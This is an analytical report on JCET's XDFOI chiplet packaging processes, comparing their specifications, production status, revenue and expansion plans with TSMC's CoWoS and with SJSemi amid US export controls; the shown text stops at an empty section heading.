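# JCET's XDFOI Chiplet Packaging and Whether It Can Replace TSMC's CoWoS in China

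## What is XDFOI, and why is it compared with CoWoS?

XDFOI is a family of chip-packaging processes that JCET Group, the largest packaging contractor in mainland China, launched in July 2021. Each process joins several chips inside one package so closely that they can work as a single larger chip. The best-known process of this kind is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and most leading AI accelerators (the processors that train and run AI models) depend on it. US export controls limit what Chinese chip designers can buy from TSMC, so people often discuss XDFOI as a possible substitute.

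### Why an AI accelerator needs more than an ordinary package

Packaging is the last stage of chipmaking. After a foundry makes the chips on a silicon wafer, a packaging company mounts each bare chip, or die, on a small circuit board called the substrate, connects the two and seals the result. For decades this was a low-cost part of the business, but in *Key Technology Trends to Watch in Advanced Semiconductor Packaging*, Jennifer Read now describes it as "a central technology platform" for high-performance computing.

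Lithography machines project a circuit pattern onto the wafer through a mask, called the reticle, and can expose at most about 858 mm² at a time. The processor die in Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, is 814 mm², which leaves almost no room to grow. A designer who wants more circuitry than fits on one die has to divide it among chiplets, small chips that are packaged together to work as one larger chip. Splitting also saves money, because a single defect can ruin a die and a big die is more likely to contain one. *算力时代来临，Chiplet 先进封装大放异彩* (2023), a Chinese brokerage's report on chiplets, puts this gain in cost and yield first among their advantages for AI chips, and also lists easier integration of fast memory.

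That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. HBM is fast mostly because its connection to the processor is wide. One stack of the generation used in the H100 has 1,024 data lines, compared with 64 on an ordinary memory module. The stack also has to sit within millimetres of the processor, because long, thin wires weaken the signal and waste power.

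An ordinary substrate doesn't have room for so many wires. If each wire is 10 µm wide with a 10 µm gap beside it, 1,024 wires take up about 20 mm of a single wiring layer, but the memory stack is only about 11 mm across. With 2 µm wires and gaps, they take up about 4 mm. Real layouts are more complicated, with several layers and grounded wires between the signals, but the fivefold difference explains why packaging companies care so much about reducing wire width and spacing by a few micrometres.

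The usual remedy is an interposer, a thin wiring layer between the chips and the substrate that connects the chips to one another. Manufacturers can make it from silicon, with the same kind of equipment that makes chips. A silicon interposer needs through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical metal connections that carry power and signals through the silicon to the substrate below. They can also build the interposer from redistribution layers (RDL), which are layers of fine metal wiring in an insulating polymer. RDL wiring is also the basis of fan-out packaging, in which the wiring spreads beyond the edge of the chip into a surrounding moulded area.

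Engineers call packaging 2.5D when the chips lie side by side on an interposer, and 3D when they are stacked. The boundaries are not entirely firm, since the contents list of an IEEE lecture on the subject has separate entries for 2.1D and 2.3D. Another brokerage report, *大算力时代下先进封装大有可为* (2023), lists solder bumps, RDL, wafers and TSVs as the four elements of advanced packaging, and identifies the TSV as the one that extends packaging from two dimensions to three. JCET marketed the absence of TSVs as an advantage of XDFOI.

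### CoWoS and the shortage

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC attaches the processor and memory to a wafer of interposers, cuts the wafer up and mounts each piece on a substrate. The original version has a silicon interposer with TSVs; TSMC later added a version with an RDL interposer and another that embeds small silicon bridges in the wiring. Demand for accelerators jumped after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but TSMC had sized its CoWoS lines for a much smaller market. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that the shortage was of CoWoS capacity, not AI chips. *China's JCET to build new plant in Shanghai* (Shen, 2026) says that packaging has become critical to Chinese chipmaking, especially because US controls restrict access to foundries such as TSMC. *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving* (Li, 2026) reports that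 packaging capacity is now tight in China too.

### JCET and its owners

JCET began in 1972 in Jiangyin, a city in China's eastern coastal province of Jiangsu, when the local authorities converted a factory to make transistors. It is now an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company, which packages and tests chips made by others. JCET's half-year report, *2025 年半年度报告* (2025), cites a ranking by the research firm ChipInsights that puts the company third in the world and first in mainland China by 2024 revenue.

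Much of JCET's business is outside mainland China. In 2015 it bought STATS ChipPAC, a larger competitor based in Singapore, and it now runs eight production sites across China, South Korea and Singapore. The overseas plants' reported revenue was 11.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, compared with 18.6 billion for the whole group. JCET's packages are therefore not necessarily made in China, even though people discuss the company as a domestic supplier.

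The Chinese state controls JCET through the conglomerate China Resources. According to JCET's stock-exchange filing of March 2024, *关于公司股东权益变动暨公司控制权拟发生变更的提示性公告*, two shareholders agreed to sell shares to a China Resources company at 29 yuan each. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the state's chip fund, sold 9.74% of JCET and still held 3.50% in June 2025, according to JCET's half-year report. A subsidiary of SMIC, China's largest foundry, sold 12.79%. The two stakes cost about 11.7 billion yuan in total.

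JCET's *关于公司控股股东及实际控制人变更的公告* (2024) formally announced in November 2024 that the company's controlling shareholder and ultimate controller had changed. The chairman, Gao Yonggang, who had earlier chaired SMIC, resigned around the same time, according to TrendForce's *China's Leading Chip Packaging Firm JCET Unveils Major Board Restructuring* (2024). JCET's *日常关联交易公告* (2025), a filing on dealings with related companies, names China Resources Company Limited as JCET's ultimate controller. It lists the chipmaker China Resources Microelectronics, which some accounts mistakenly name as the buyer, as another company under the same parent. The stake was still 22.53% in mid-2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *JCET H1 Revenue Up 5% YoY* (2026). Both sellers already had ties to the state, so the sale moved shares between state-linked owners rather than nationalising a private firm.

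### From launch to volume production

On 6 July 2021 JCET (2021) introduced XDFOI as a "silicon based, TSV-free" form of ultra-high-density fan-out packaging. The company promised higher performance, higher reliability and lower cost than "2.5D TSV-based packaging technologies", but gave no figures. It intended XDFOI for processors, graphics chips, programmable chips, and chips for AI and 5G, with chiplets and HBM together in one package. According to the release's summary, validation and mass production would be "completed" in the second half of 2022, but the chief technology officer, Choon Heung Lee, expected mass production only to begin then, after customer trials.

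On 5 January 2023, a few days after that window closed, JCET (2023) announced that XDFOI had "entered the stage of high volume manufacturing (HVM) as planned". The company said it had also reached volume production of packages with 4 nm chips for international customers, the largest measuring about 1,500 mm². China Daily's *JCET hits significant high-tech microchip milestone* (2023) quoted unnamed experts who called this a breakthrough for China's packaging industry.

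The 4 nm figure refers to the process generation used to make the chips, which JCET only packages. A foundry had to make them first, and no mainland foundry was producing 4 nm chips at the time. JCET did not name the customers or the packaging plant, and it could have done the work at its factories in Korea or Singapore. The announcement is fairly good evidence that foreign customers trusted JCET with expensive chips, but it does not show that China had a 2.5D packaging line for AI accelerators.

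Accounts of how far production had progressed also vary a little. Gao (2023), in *Chinese leading packaging company JCET starts mass production*, wrote that JCET had "shipped" the 4 nm products and that the process had reached "stable" mass production. JCET used "high volume" in its English release, but now uses "stable mass production" on its website. The two phrases differ in meaning because a process can be stable at quite small volumes. JCET did not give a quantity with either phrase.

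Most of the later milestones concern factories. In August 2025 JCET again reported that XDFOI was in mass production, with uses in high-performance computing, AI, 5G and cars. It said in the same report that JCET Microelectronics, its Jiangyin subsidiary for high-end advanced packaging, was still bringing in its first products and had no revenue from volume production. By April 2026 JCET (2026) was reporting that the subsidiary had sped up its capacity expansion during 2025. The company also said it would raise research spending in several areas, including high-density multi-dimensional integration, the phrase it uses to describe XDFOI.

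In June 2026, JCET opened a plant at its Chengdong site in Jiangyin for AI computing, power modules and data centres (Li, 2026, *JCET opens 3D packaging plant to target AI power modules, CPO demand*). Later that month, it announced a 7.8 billion yuan factory in the Lin-gang area of Shanghai. According to Shen, the first phase is due to be completed in the second half of 2028, so the factory cannot package Chinese accelerators before then. By August, JCET had registered the subsidiary that is to build it.

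### One name for several processes

The 2021 release uses "2.5D" only to label the competing technology. Eighteen months later, JCET described what it had launched in 2021 as a platform "covering 2D, 2.5D, and 3D Chiplet integration technologies". Sources also explain the name differently. JCET's half-year report explains XDFOI as an extremely high-density fan-out packaging solution, while the Chinese semiconductor news site ijiwei expands it as "multidimensional fan-out integration".

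The brokerage Huajin Securities listed the members of the XDFOI family in *XDFOI™平台为支撑，吹响算力/存力/汽车三重奏* (December 2023). In the table below, "chip-first" means that the manufacturer embeds the chips and then builds the wiring on them, and "chip-last" means that it builds the wiring first and then attaches the chips.

| Type of XDFOI | Method of assembly | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2D | Chip-first or chip-last | Cars, mobile devices, communications equipment |
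| 2.5D | Chip-last | Computing, cars |
| 3D | Chip on chip | Medical devices, sensors |

Of these, the 2.5D type is the counterpart of CoWoS. The statement "XDFOI is in production" would be true even if JCET were making only 2D packages for phones or network equipment, and so would nearly every word of the January 2023 announcement. JCET may well have been making 2.5D packages at the time, but establishing whether it was packaging AI processors with HBM requires evidence about the 2.5D type in particular.

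### Two meanings of "alternative"

The comparison with CoWoS comes partly from JCET, though the company has made it carefully. Neither its 2021 release nor its 2023 release mentions CoWoS, but the 2021 text compares XDFOI with TSV-based 2.5D packaging in general, of which CoWoS was the obvious example. In a reply that ijiwei printed after a passage on silicon interposers, JCET pointed to XDFOI as its platform for 2.5D and 3D packaging. Brokers go further and match XDFOI to the same customers as CoWoS. Huajin Securities considers XDFOI's high-end versions suited to AI chips and other processors that need a lot of computing power and dense integration.

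All of these are engineering claims that XDFOI can do the same job as CoWoS. One can test them against wire widths, interposer sizes, the number of HBM stacks in a package and the share of packages that work.

Much of the press coverage is instead concerned with whether Chinese companies can get their accelerators packaged at all. Shen connects JCET's new factory with restricted access to TSMC, and Li writes of "domestic substitution". JCET uses similar language. Wallstreetcn reports that the company attributed its growth in the first half of 2026 partly to the replacement of foreign semiconductors with Chinese ones. An alternative in this sense has to be available in quantity, from plants that foreign governments cannot easily cut off from equipment and materials. It does not have to match CoWoS, because a Chinese designer can plan a chip around a somewhat coarser or smaller package if that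 is what is available.

Matching CoWoS technically and being a useful substitute for it in China are separate tests, and XDFOI could pass one and fail the other. A 2.5D line in Korea that matched TSMC's in every respect would be of little use to a Chinese designer if export controls blocked access to it. A less capable line in Jiangyin might be very useful if it had spare capacity.

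## How is an XDFOI package built, and how does it measure up to CoWoS?

JCET engineers presented XDFOI at a packaging conference in Arizona in March 2023, two months after the company announced volume production. Their slides, *Warpage and Reliability Study of Large Size XDFOI FO-MCM fcBGA* (Yang, Xu et al., 2023), describe each step of the process and list the dimensions that JCET could manufacture or planned to.

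### Wiring first or chips first

The chip-last process, which the slides call "RDL-first", competes with CoWoS. The engineers start with a carrier, a flat, stiff plate that they will later remove, and build the redistribution layers on it one at a time. Each layer has an insulating polymer film and a pattern of copper wires, with vias (small copper-filled holes) connecting it to the layer below. A cross-section in the slides has four layers of copper and four of polymer.

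Next they turn the chips face down and solder them to the wiring through microbumps. They fill the narrow gap under the chips with a resin called underfill, which protects the joints, and cover the whole wafer in moulding compound. The moulded wafer now holds together by itself, so they remove the carrier. They grind the top until the backs of the chips are bare, which helps heat escape, and put larger solder bumps on the underside, where the carrier was. They can also coat the backs of the chips with metal, which JCET says improves cooling and electromagnetic shielding. They then cut the wafer into modules and solder each one to a substrate.

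Power and signals travel between the chips and the substrate through the vias in the polymer. There is no silicon in between, so the package needs no TSVs.

In the chip-first process, engineers put the chips on the carrier, mould them into an artificial wafer and build the wiring directly on their faces. This saves steps because the copper connects to the chips without microbumps or underfill, but a flaw in the wiring ruins the chips beneath it, which may be worth far more than the wiring. With RDL-first, the manufacturer can inspect the wiring and attach chips only where it works.

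Kao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Large-size multi-layered fan-out RDL multi-chip module packaging*, compared the chip-first and chip-last processes at Siliconware, a Taiwanese packaging company. In their simulations, the stress on the top wiring layer was 90% higher in a chip-first package with six layers, and 127% higher with one layer, because a chip-last package has underfill to absorb some of the strain. Real chip-first wafers also warped more, and some lost copper wires near the edge. The yield of the chip-last wiring was over 98.5%, while the chip-first yield fell as the number of layers rose from two to five. The article promotes Siliconware's own chip-last package, but the mechanism is plausible. The conclusion matters most for HBM, because few manufacturers would want to put expensive memory stacks in a module before knowing whether its wiring works.

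### What JCET can make

JCET has published the main dimensions of XDFOI in three instalments. The slides divide them into a "standard" and an "advanced" version.

| Specification | Standard | Advanced | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line width and spacing | 2/2 µm | 1.5/2.5 µm | July 2021 (standard), March 2023 (advanced) |
| Maximum RDL layers | 5 | 6 | March 2023 |
| Smallest via | 10 µm | 8 µm | March 2023 |
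| Smallest pad around a via | 20 µm | 17 µm | March 2023 |
| Microbump pitch | 40 µm | 40 µm | January 2023 |
| Interposer thickness | 50 µm | Not given | January 2023 |
| Largest size | 44 × 44 mm | 65 × 65 mm, planned for 2024 | March 2023 |

The advanced version doesn't fit any more wires into a layer, because a 1.5 µm wire with a 2.5 µm gap repeats every 4 µm, the same as a 2 µm wire with a 2 µm gap. The wider gap should reduce interference between neighbouring wires. Any extra wiring has to come from the sixth layer and the smaller vias.

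The increase in size is more substantial. A 44 × 44 mm interposer covers 1,936 mm², or 2.3 reticles, and a 65 × 65 mm one covers 4,225 mm², or 4.9 reticles. The slide labels the smaller size "reticle size", which presumably refers to the exposure field of the coarser lithography machines that packaging companies use. If so, making a larger interposer requires joining several exposures accurately.

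The packages JCET was shipping were smaller than either. The largest in its January 2023 announcement measured about 1,500 mm², or 1.7 reticles. If that figure is for the whole package, the interposer was smaller still.

JCET does not seem to have announced a 65 × 65 mm package wired with RDL alone, in 2024 or since. It did not report a larger package until December 2026, and that one has pieces of silicon in the wiring.

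### Is 2/2 µm enough for HBM?

Wires that repeat every 4 µm give 250 wires per millimetre in each layer. Bumps with a 40 µm pitch give 25 per millimetre in each direction, or 625 per square millimetre.

One layer has room for 2,750 wires along the 11 mm edge of an HBM3 stack. Alternating signal wires with grounded ones, as TSMC does in its own RDL interposers, would leave 1,375 signals per layer. The stack has 1,024 data lines and several hundred more for commands, clocks and error correction, which is slightly more than one layer can hold. Two signal layers are enough, and engineers have published HBM3 designs that need no more than two. Those two layers and the ground layers that shield them fit within JCET's limit of five.

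HBM4 is harder because it has 2,048 data lines in roughly the same width. By the same arithmetic, those lines need about three signal layers, and adding the shielding could use up all six layers of the advanced version. Real layouts are also less dense than 250 wires per millimetre, because a 20 µm pad takes the space of five wires wherever a signal changes layer.

Silicon has much more spare wiring capacity. SemiWiki, an industry news site, gave a line width and spacing of 0.4/0.4 µm for the silicon bridges in one version of CoWoS, which works out to 1,250 wires per millimetre per layer, five times as many.

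The microbumps are dense enough for memory. At 625 per square millimetre, all the data lines of an HBM3 stack fit in less than 2 mm², and HBM spaces its own bumps further apart. A finer pitch is more useful for connecting two processor dies that have to work as one.

### Warpage

Silicon expands much less than copper, polymer or moulding compound when heated, so a wafer that combines them bends as it cools. Severe bending can disrupt the production line or keep some bumps from reaching their pads. The problem is generally worse in larger packages.

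Yang and colleagues tested eight layouts of a 1,200 mm² fan-out part (1.4 reticles), with the silicon in one to four pieces of various thicknesses, and mounted the parts in 6,000 mm² packages. The number of pieces made little difference. Moulded wafers with two, three or four equally thick chips per module bent by 1.57 to 1.63 mm. Thickness mattered far more. Among the three-chip layouts, one with a different thickness throughout bent by 2.35 mm and another by 3.13 mm. The bend in that last wafer reached 4.06 mm after the first polymer layer, and the engineers had to correct it before continuing. By the second metal layer, the five layouts they tracked were bent by 1.23 to 2.02 mm.

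All eight layouts then passed electrical tests and ultrasound scans, both after exposure to moisture and after 1,000 temperature cycles.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a different kind of XDFOI than the one that would carry HBM. The tested parts were chip-first, with only two metal layers and bumps at least 180 µm apart. They had none of the microbump joints that an RDL-first package depends on. JCET also ran the test itself and used few samples, with three parts of each type for one set of warpage measurements and a single finished package for another.

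The better comparison for those parts is InFO_oS, a fan-out process that TSMC sells alongside CoWoS. TSMC's *Off-chip Interconnect* describes a 2,100 mm² version with five layers of 2/2 µm wiring and ten chiplets. Siliconware's work is more relevant to the RDL-first design, though it provides no data on JCET's factory. Its 2,000 mm² chip-last module had six wiring layers and also survived 1,000 cycles.

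JCET's engineers have since written about the RDL-first type under the name XDFOI-O (the O is for "organic", after the insulating polymer). Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024) warn in *Study on the Manufacturability of X Dimension Fan Out Integration Package* that a poor arrangement of chips can concentrate stress and warp the wafer enough to interfere with production. Thinning the wafer can also build up stress on one chiplet until it cracks. They use simulation to compare remedies, such as adding blank "dummy" chips as stiffeners, changing the thickness of the chiplets or extending the underfill. A chip designer who wants to use XDFOI-O therefore has to settle the layout with JCET, and cannot assume that a layout that works on silicon will also work on XDFOI-O.

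### Three kinds of CoWoS

TSMC's three versions of CoWoS differ in their interposers. CoWoS-S has a silicon interposer that can reach 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 mm², according to TSMC's *CoWoS* page. TSMC recommends the other two for anything larger. CoWoS-R has an RDL interposer with 2/2 µm wiring and has been in volume production since 2023. CoWoS-L has small silicon bridges embedded in an RDL interposer where two chips meet, so that the densest wiring is only where the designer needs it. Its first 3.5-reticle version went into volume production in 2024.

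The XDFOI that JCET described in 2023 closely matches CoWoS-R. The wires are the same width, and XDFOI has five layers, compared with up to six for CoWoS-R in SemiWiki's account of an earlier TSMC symposium. XDFOI was slightly larger on paper, at 2.3 reticles compared with the 2.1 that SemiWiki gave for CoWoS-R. But Nvidia's H100 uses CoWoS-S, and its larger Blackwell accelerators use CoWoS-L. So for several years, the "domestic CoWoS" was at best equivalent to the version of CoWoS that mattered least for the largest accelerators.

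JCET now has counterparts to the other two. On 3 December 2026, it told a conference of packaging developers that XDFOI-T and XDFOI-B were both in small-batch production, according to IT之家's *长电科技：3 倍光罩尺寸 XDFOI-T、5.5 倍光罩尺寸 XDFOI-B 均已小批量生产* (2026). XDFOI-T has a silicon interposer with TSVs and is 3 times the reticle size. XDFOI-B combines silicon bridges with RDL wiring and is 5.5 times the reticle size. JCET also launched a separate platform for optical connections at the conference, according to DIGITIMES's *長電科技XDIPE搶進AI高速光互連 全場景布局NPO、CPO、OIO* (2026).

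The table also includes SJ Semiconductor (SJSemi, 盛合晶微), JCET's rival in Jiangyin, which described the state of its technology in its *2026 年半年度报告* (2026).

| Interposer | TSMC | JCET | SJSemi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon with TSVs | CoWoS-S: up to 3.3 reticles, volume production | XDFOI-T: 3 reticles, small batches | SmartPoser-Si: about 3 reticles, large-scale production |
| RDL only | CoWoS-R: 2/2 µm, volume production | XDFOI-O: 2/2 µm, 2.3 reticles (2023 figure), no separate production status | SmartPoser-RDL: 2/2 µm, six layers, small trial production |
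| RDL with silicon bridges | CoWoS-L: 3.5 reticles in volume since 2024 | XDFOI-B: 5.5 reticles, small batches | SmartPoser-BD: full process validated, 6-reticle process developed |

TSMC (2026) said in April that it was producing CoWoS at 5.5 reticles. It did not name the version, but that is too large for CoWoS-S. Judged by area alone, JCET has therefore caught up with what TSMC is making today.

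The remaining difference between the companies is in yield and production volume. TrendForce (2026) reported in August that yields on TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages were consistently above 98% across several customers' AI products. Such a package can hold up to 12 HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware, so one failure can waste a lot of working silicon. JCET has disclosed the sizes of its new packages but not their yield, wire width or number of memory stacks. Its "small-batch" production might mean that customers are still qualifying the first parts.

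TSMC also plans to make its packages larger, with a 14-reticle package holding 20 HBM stacks in 2028 and a larger one in 2029. JCET is developing a 3.5-reticle silicon interposer and an 8-reticle bridge package with customers, but IT之家 gives no date for either.

SJSemi looks stronger than JCET in silicon interposers, at least by each company's own description. It makes them in quantity at about the size that JCET has only just begun to produce in small batches. It also reports volume production of microbumps with a 20 µm pitch, which fits four times as many per square millimetre as JCET's 40 µm. SJSemi says its silicon-interposer technology is not a generation behind the world's leaders. That is fair by area, since 3 reticles is close to the limit of CoWoS-S, but not for bridges, which TSMC already produces in volume and SJSemi does not yet.

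### Who makes the silicon?

JCET launched XDFOI as "TSV-free", but less than two years later the family chart in the 2023 slides already included a version with a silicon TSV interposer, so XDFOI-T is not quite the reversal it seems. It is less clear whether JCET makes the interposers.

In August 2026 JCET announced that it had made sample TSVs with a partner, which 第一财经's *面向2.5D/3D先进封装 长电科技高深宽比TSV研发取得突破* (2026) also reported. The holes were 1.5 µm wide and 17 µm deep, a ratio of 11.3 to 1. Narrow, deep holes are difficult to etch straight, line evenly with insulation and metal, and fill with copper without leaving gaps. According to IT之家's *长电科技完成 1.5μm 小孔径 11.3:1 高深宽比 TSV（硅通孔）试制* (2026), the work laid a foundation for "exploring" the manufacture of complete silicon interposers.

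JCET was still exploring interposer manufacture in August, so it is unlikely to have been making 3-reticle interposers by December. More likely, a foundry supplies the interposers for XDFOI-T and JCET assembles the package, a common division of labour among packaging companies. The August samples also don't look like ordinary interposer vias, which are usually several times wider and deeper. JCET names 3D stacking as another use for the vias, and they may be better suited to that.

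### Cheaper and more reliable?

JCET claimed at launch that XDFOI offers lower cost, higher reliability and higher performance. The cost claim is the easiest to accept, because silicon interposers need chipmaking equipment and defects ruin more of them as they get larger. Kao and colleagues say that fan-out modules cost less because they avoid the interposer, and that the packaging company can build the wiring while it waits for the chips. JCET adds that the RDL interposer can take over some of the substrate's wiring, which allows a smaller substrate. Neither JCET nor Kao and colleagues give a price, and both sell the type of packaging they describe as cheaper. The cost per working package also depends on yield, which JCET has not disclosed.

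TSMC partly supports JCET's claim of "higher" reliability, and it has less reason to favor RDL because it also sells silicon interposers. TSMC says the RDL interposer is relatively flexible, so it cushions the mismatch between the processor and the substrate and greatly reduces strain around the solder bumps. JCET's own studies show that this flexibility also leads to warpage during manufacture. JCET's 1,000-cycle test included no silicon-interposer package for comparison, so it cannot show that XDFOI is more reliable.

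Which material performs better depends on what limits the design. Silicon weakens fast signals more than polymer does. *Heterogeneous Integration Using Organic Interposer Technology* (2020), a paper from the American packaging company Amkor, put the limit for connections across a silicon interposer at about 4 GHz, or roughly 8 gigabits per second on each wire, which is about the speed of HBM4. But silicon can fit many more wires, which can make up for their lower speed, and a silicon bridge keeps them very short. Silicon interposers can also hold capacitors that steady the power supply to the processor.

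Chinese customers seem to have preferred silicon interposers so far. SJSemi offers both silicon and RDL versions, but only the silicon version is in large-scale production, while the RDL version is still in small trials. Part of the reason may be that a chip designed for CoWoS-S is easier to move to another silicon interposer than to a polymer one. JCET has probably heard the same requests, and it would have had little reason to develop XDFOI-T if XDFOI-O had been better on all three counts.

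## How much does JCET make, and who uses it?

JCET reports revenue by market and by subsidiary but not by packaging process, so it publishes no sales figure for XDFOI. The closest available figure is the revenue of its Jiangyin subsidiary, JCET Microelectronics, which was about 204 million yuan in 2025, or 0.5% of the group's revenue.

### The dedicated plant

JCET Microelectronics had revenue of 42.7 million yuan and a loss of 128 million in the first half of 2025, according to JCET's unaudited half-year report. It had 3.5 billion yuan of assets by then, so JCET had built a substantial factory. Since volume production had not begun there, this revenue probably came from samples, trial runs and engineering work. JCET attributed a 24% fall in the group's net profit partly to plants that had not yet begun volume production.

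The full-year figure is second-hand, from a Kaiyuan Securities (2026) brokerage note on JCET's annual results, *营收创历史新高，百亿资本开支奠定增长动能*. Subtracting first-half revenue leaves about 161 million yuan for the second half, nearly four times as much. Kaiyuan also reports that the plant's high-end products had reached volume production and that utilisation was rising steadily, which fits the jump in revenue.

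JCET made substantive progress during 2025 in moving 2.5D packaging into volume production, according to another brokerage note on the same results, *2025 年收入同比增长 8%，运算电子增速达 42.6%* (胡, 叶 and colleagues, 2026). If 2.5D packaging was still moving into volume production two years after the January 2023 announcement, the early production was probably of simpler packages or small numbers of 2.5D ones.

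The plant's progress since then is harder to judge because JCET (2026) gave growth rates by market, but no revenue by plant, when it announced its results for the first half of 2026.

### Does JCET make XDFOI anywhere else?

JCET was probably making XDFOI at a plant other than JCET Microelectronics, because the same half-year report that said XDFOI was in volume production showed no volume revenue at JCET Microelectronics. Otherwise, JCET was using the term "volume production" very loosely.

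The report does not identify the plant, but the several candidates are all much larger than JCET Microelectronics. The table gives results for the first half of 2025. The overseas figures are the yuan conversions in *长电科技 2025年中报点评* (Changjiang Securities, 2025).

| Subsidiary | Revenue (million yuan) | Net profit (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| JCET STATS ChipPAC Korea | 6,558 | −16 |
| STATS ChipPAC Management, Singapore | 6,096 | 518 |
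| SanDisk Semiconductor, Shanghai | 1,624 | 68 |
| Jiangyin Changdian Advanced Packaging | 1,014 | 279 |
| JCET Microelectronics, Jiangyin | 43 | −128 |

Jiangyin Changdian Advanced Packaging is the most likely domestic site for the simpler types of XDFOI, because it specialises in wafer-level packaging and already builds redistribution layers. Its profit more than doubled in the first half of 2025. JCET attributed the increase to full order books and the rising value of its combined packaging and testing service, and did not mention XDFOI.

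The 204 million yuan figure leaves out any XDFOI packages from other plants, and it may include work at JCET Microelectronics unrelated to XDFOI. It is still the best available indicator for the 2.5D type in China, because JCET built that plant for its most advanced work.

### Why the bigger figures don't measure XDFOI

JCET (2026) reported 27 billion yuan of revenue "associated with advanced packaging" in 2025, more than two-thirds of the company's total and over 130 times the revenue of JCET Microelectronics. The category includes wafer-level packaging, which manufacturers have used for years on small, single-die phone chips. Communications was still JCET's largest market in 2025, at 36.4% of revenue, so much of the 27 billion yuan probably came from parts for phones and network equipment.

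JCET's computing segment brought in 30.9% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about 9.6 billion yuan, up 54% from a year earlier. But the segment covers much more than processors. Shanghai Securities News, reporting the third-quarter results, describes it as mainly serving the computing, memory, connection and power-supply needs of AI data centres. A package for flash memory or a power module can count towards it without having an interposer.

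Changjiang Securities' percentages imply that JCET's computing revenue rose by about 1.7 billion yuan, or more than 70%, in the first half of 2025. JCET had recently bought 80% of SanDisk's flash-memory packaging factory in Shanghai, which it said would expand its share of the storage and computing markets. The factory had 1.6 billion yuan of revenue in the same six months. If JCET books most of that under computing, nearly all of the increase came from the purchase and very little from AI accelerators.

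The purchase cannot explain the growth in 2026, because the previous year's figures already included the factory. AI is a much better explanation, and JCET also cites it. But the revenue could come from any of the company's plants and from many kinds of package.

The term "2.5D" is ambiguous too. JCET's half-year report also uses it for a vertical power module that supplies current to a processor. The module was already in volume production in 2025 and is based on system-in-package technology, an older way of combining components. A statement that JCET makes 2.5D products for AI data centres could refer to these modules.

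### The expansion

In October 2026, JCET's board raised the year's planned fixed investment from 9.98 billion yuan to 17.31 billion. At a results briefing that month, chief financial officer Liang Zheng said the extra money would go mainly to advanced packaging lines, because demand was growing and important customer projects were moving faster. JCET did not name the customers.

The company may not spend it all on time. It had invested almost 8.9 billion yuan by the end of September, which leaves 8.4 billion for the last three months. In 2025, it planned 8.5 billion yuan of fixed investment, but its capital spending was 6.3 billion, according to Kaiyuan's figures. Payments often lag behind orders, so JCET may not have cancelled anything, but an investment plan is a poor guide to how much equipment is running.

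JCET's management told investors in August that capacity was doubling in 2026 and that a larger amount of core capacity would follow in 2027, but did not give a starting level. If the doubling applied to JCET Microelectronics and its revenue rose in proportion, the plant's revenue would be about 400 million yuan a year, which is still small for the industry. Management also expected advanced packaging to remain in short supply for several years.

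The company has described the purpose of each site only in general terms:

| Site | Intended work | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| JCET Microelectronics, Jiangyin | High-end advanced packaging | Added capacity in 2025 and 2026 |
| Chengdong, Jiangyin | AI computing, power modules, data centres | New facility opened in June 2026 |
| Lin-gang, Shanghai | AI computing, high-performance chips, dense memory, cars | First phase due in the second half of 2028 |
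| South Korea | High-end packaging for foreign chipmakers and AI customers | Bringing in new products during 2026 |
| Singapore | Data-centre products | Converting from older work |

JCET has not said which of these sites will make the silicon-interposer and silicon-bridge versions of XDFOI. The extra capacity that managers promised for 2027 has to come from existing sites, most likely Jiangyin, because the Lin-gang factory will not be ready in time.

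The 7.8 billion yuan for Lin-gang includes 4 billion of registered capital for the subsidiary that will run the plant, which JCET describes as a "high-end" packaging and testing factory. Li (2026), in *Chinese chip packaging giant JCET plans US$1.1b AI chip packaging plant*, lists dense memory and automotive electronics among the plant's intended products, so it will not package only accelerators. The plant is separate from JCET's existing automotive plant in Lin-gang, which finished preparing its production line in 2025.

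After its share price rose sharply in June 2026, JCET warned in a notice required by stock exchange rules that problems with land, building permits, environmental approval or late equipment could delay the project's construction. It added that packaging companies take a relatively long time to get from investment to volume production, because customers have to validate the products, and that output might grow more slowly than expected. This process has already been slow at JCET Microelectronics, which had billions of yuan of assets in mid-2025 but almost nothing to sell.

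### How JCET compares with SJSemi and TSMC

SJSemi's multi-chip packaging business brought in about 1.83 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 53.66% of the company's total revenue. In the first half of 2025, it brought in about 1.78 billion yuan, roughly 42 times JCET Microelectronics' revenue in the same period. SJSemi's figures include some 3D packages as well as 2.5D ones, but adjusting for that could not plausibly close the gap.

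SJSemi's listing prospectus cites a consultancy's estimate that the company had about 85% of mainland China's 2.5D packaging revenue in 2024. JCET Microelectronics was still preparing for production then, so SJSemi plausibly had a dominant share. That share has probably fallen since, because JCET and others are adding production lines.

SJSemi's multi-chip revenue grew by only 2.6% in the year to the first half of 2026, which is strange for a market leader during an AI boom. SJSemi reported that demand was still growing but the core materials for multi-chip packaging were in short supply. It did not say which materials were short or how many sales it lost as a result. If the shortage held SJSemi back, JCET's new lines could run into the same problem, and the two companies would be competing for the same supplies.

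JCET and SJSemi are both expanding anyway. SJSemi started work on a 9.8 billion yuan project in Jiangyin in May 2026 and on a 10 billion yuan factory for 3D packaging in Lin-gang in June. By August, Yicai (第一财经) had counted more than 39 billion yuan of expansion plans among Chinese packaging companies. JCET's 7.8 billion yuan factory will face more competition than SJSemi did when it had the market to itself.

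TSMC operates on a much larger scale. It does not publish its CoWoS capacity, but most analysts' forecasts in 2025 put it at 70,000 to 80,000 wafers a month by the end of that year and above 100,000 by the end of 2026. JCET has not published a wafer capacity for its 2.5D lines, and there seems to be no well-sourced outside estimate.

JCET Microelectronics had revenue of about 22 million dollars in the second half of 2025. If customers paid it 5,000 to 10,000 dollars to package each wafer, it processed roughly 375 to 750 wafers a month, or at most about 1% of TSMC's capacity. These prices are assumptions, but even at 2,000 dollars a wafer, the share would be below 3%.

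This is an estimate of the volume the plant sold, not its capacity, and JCET has expanded the plant since. That volume would have to grow more than tenfold to reach a tenth of TSMC's 2025 capacity.

### Who uses XDFOI?

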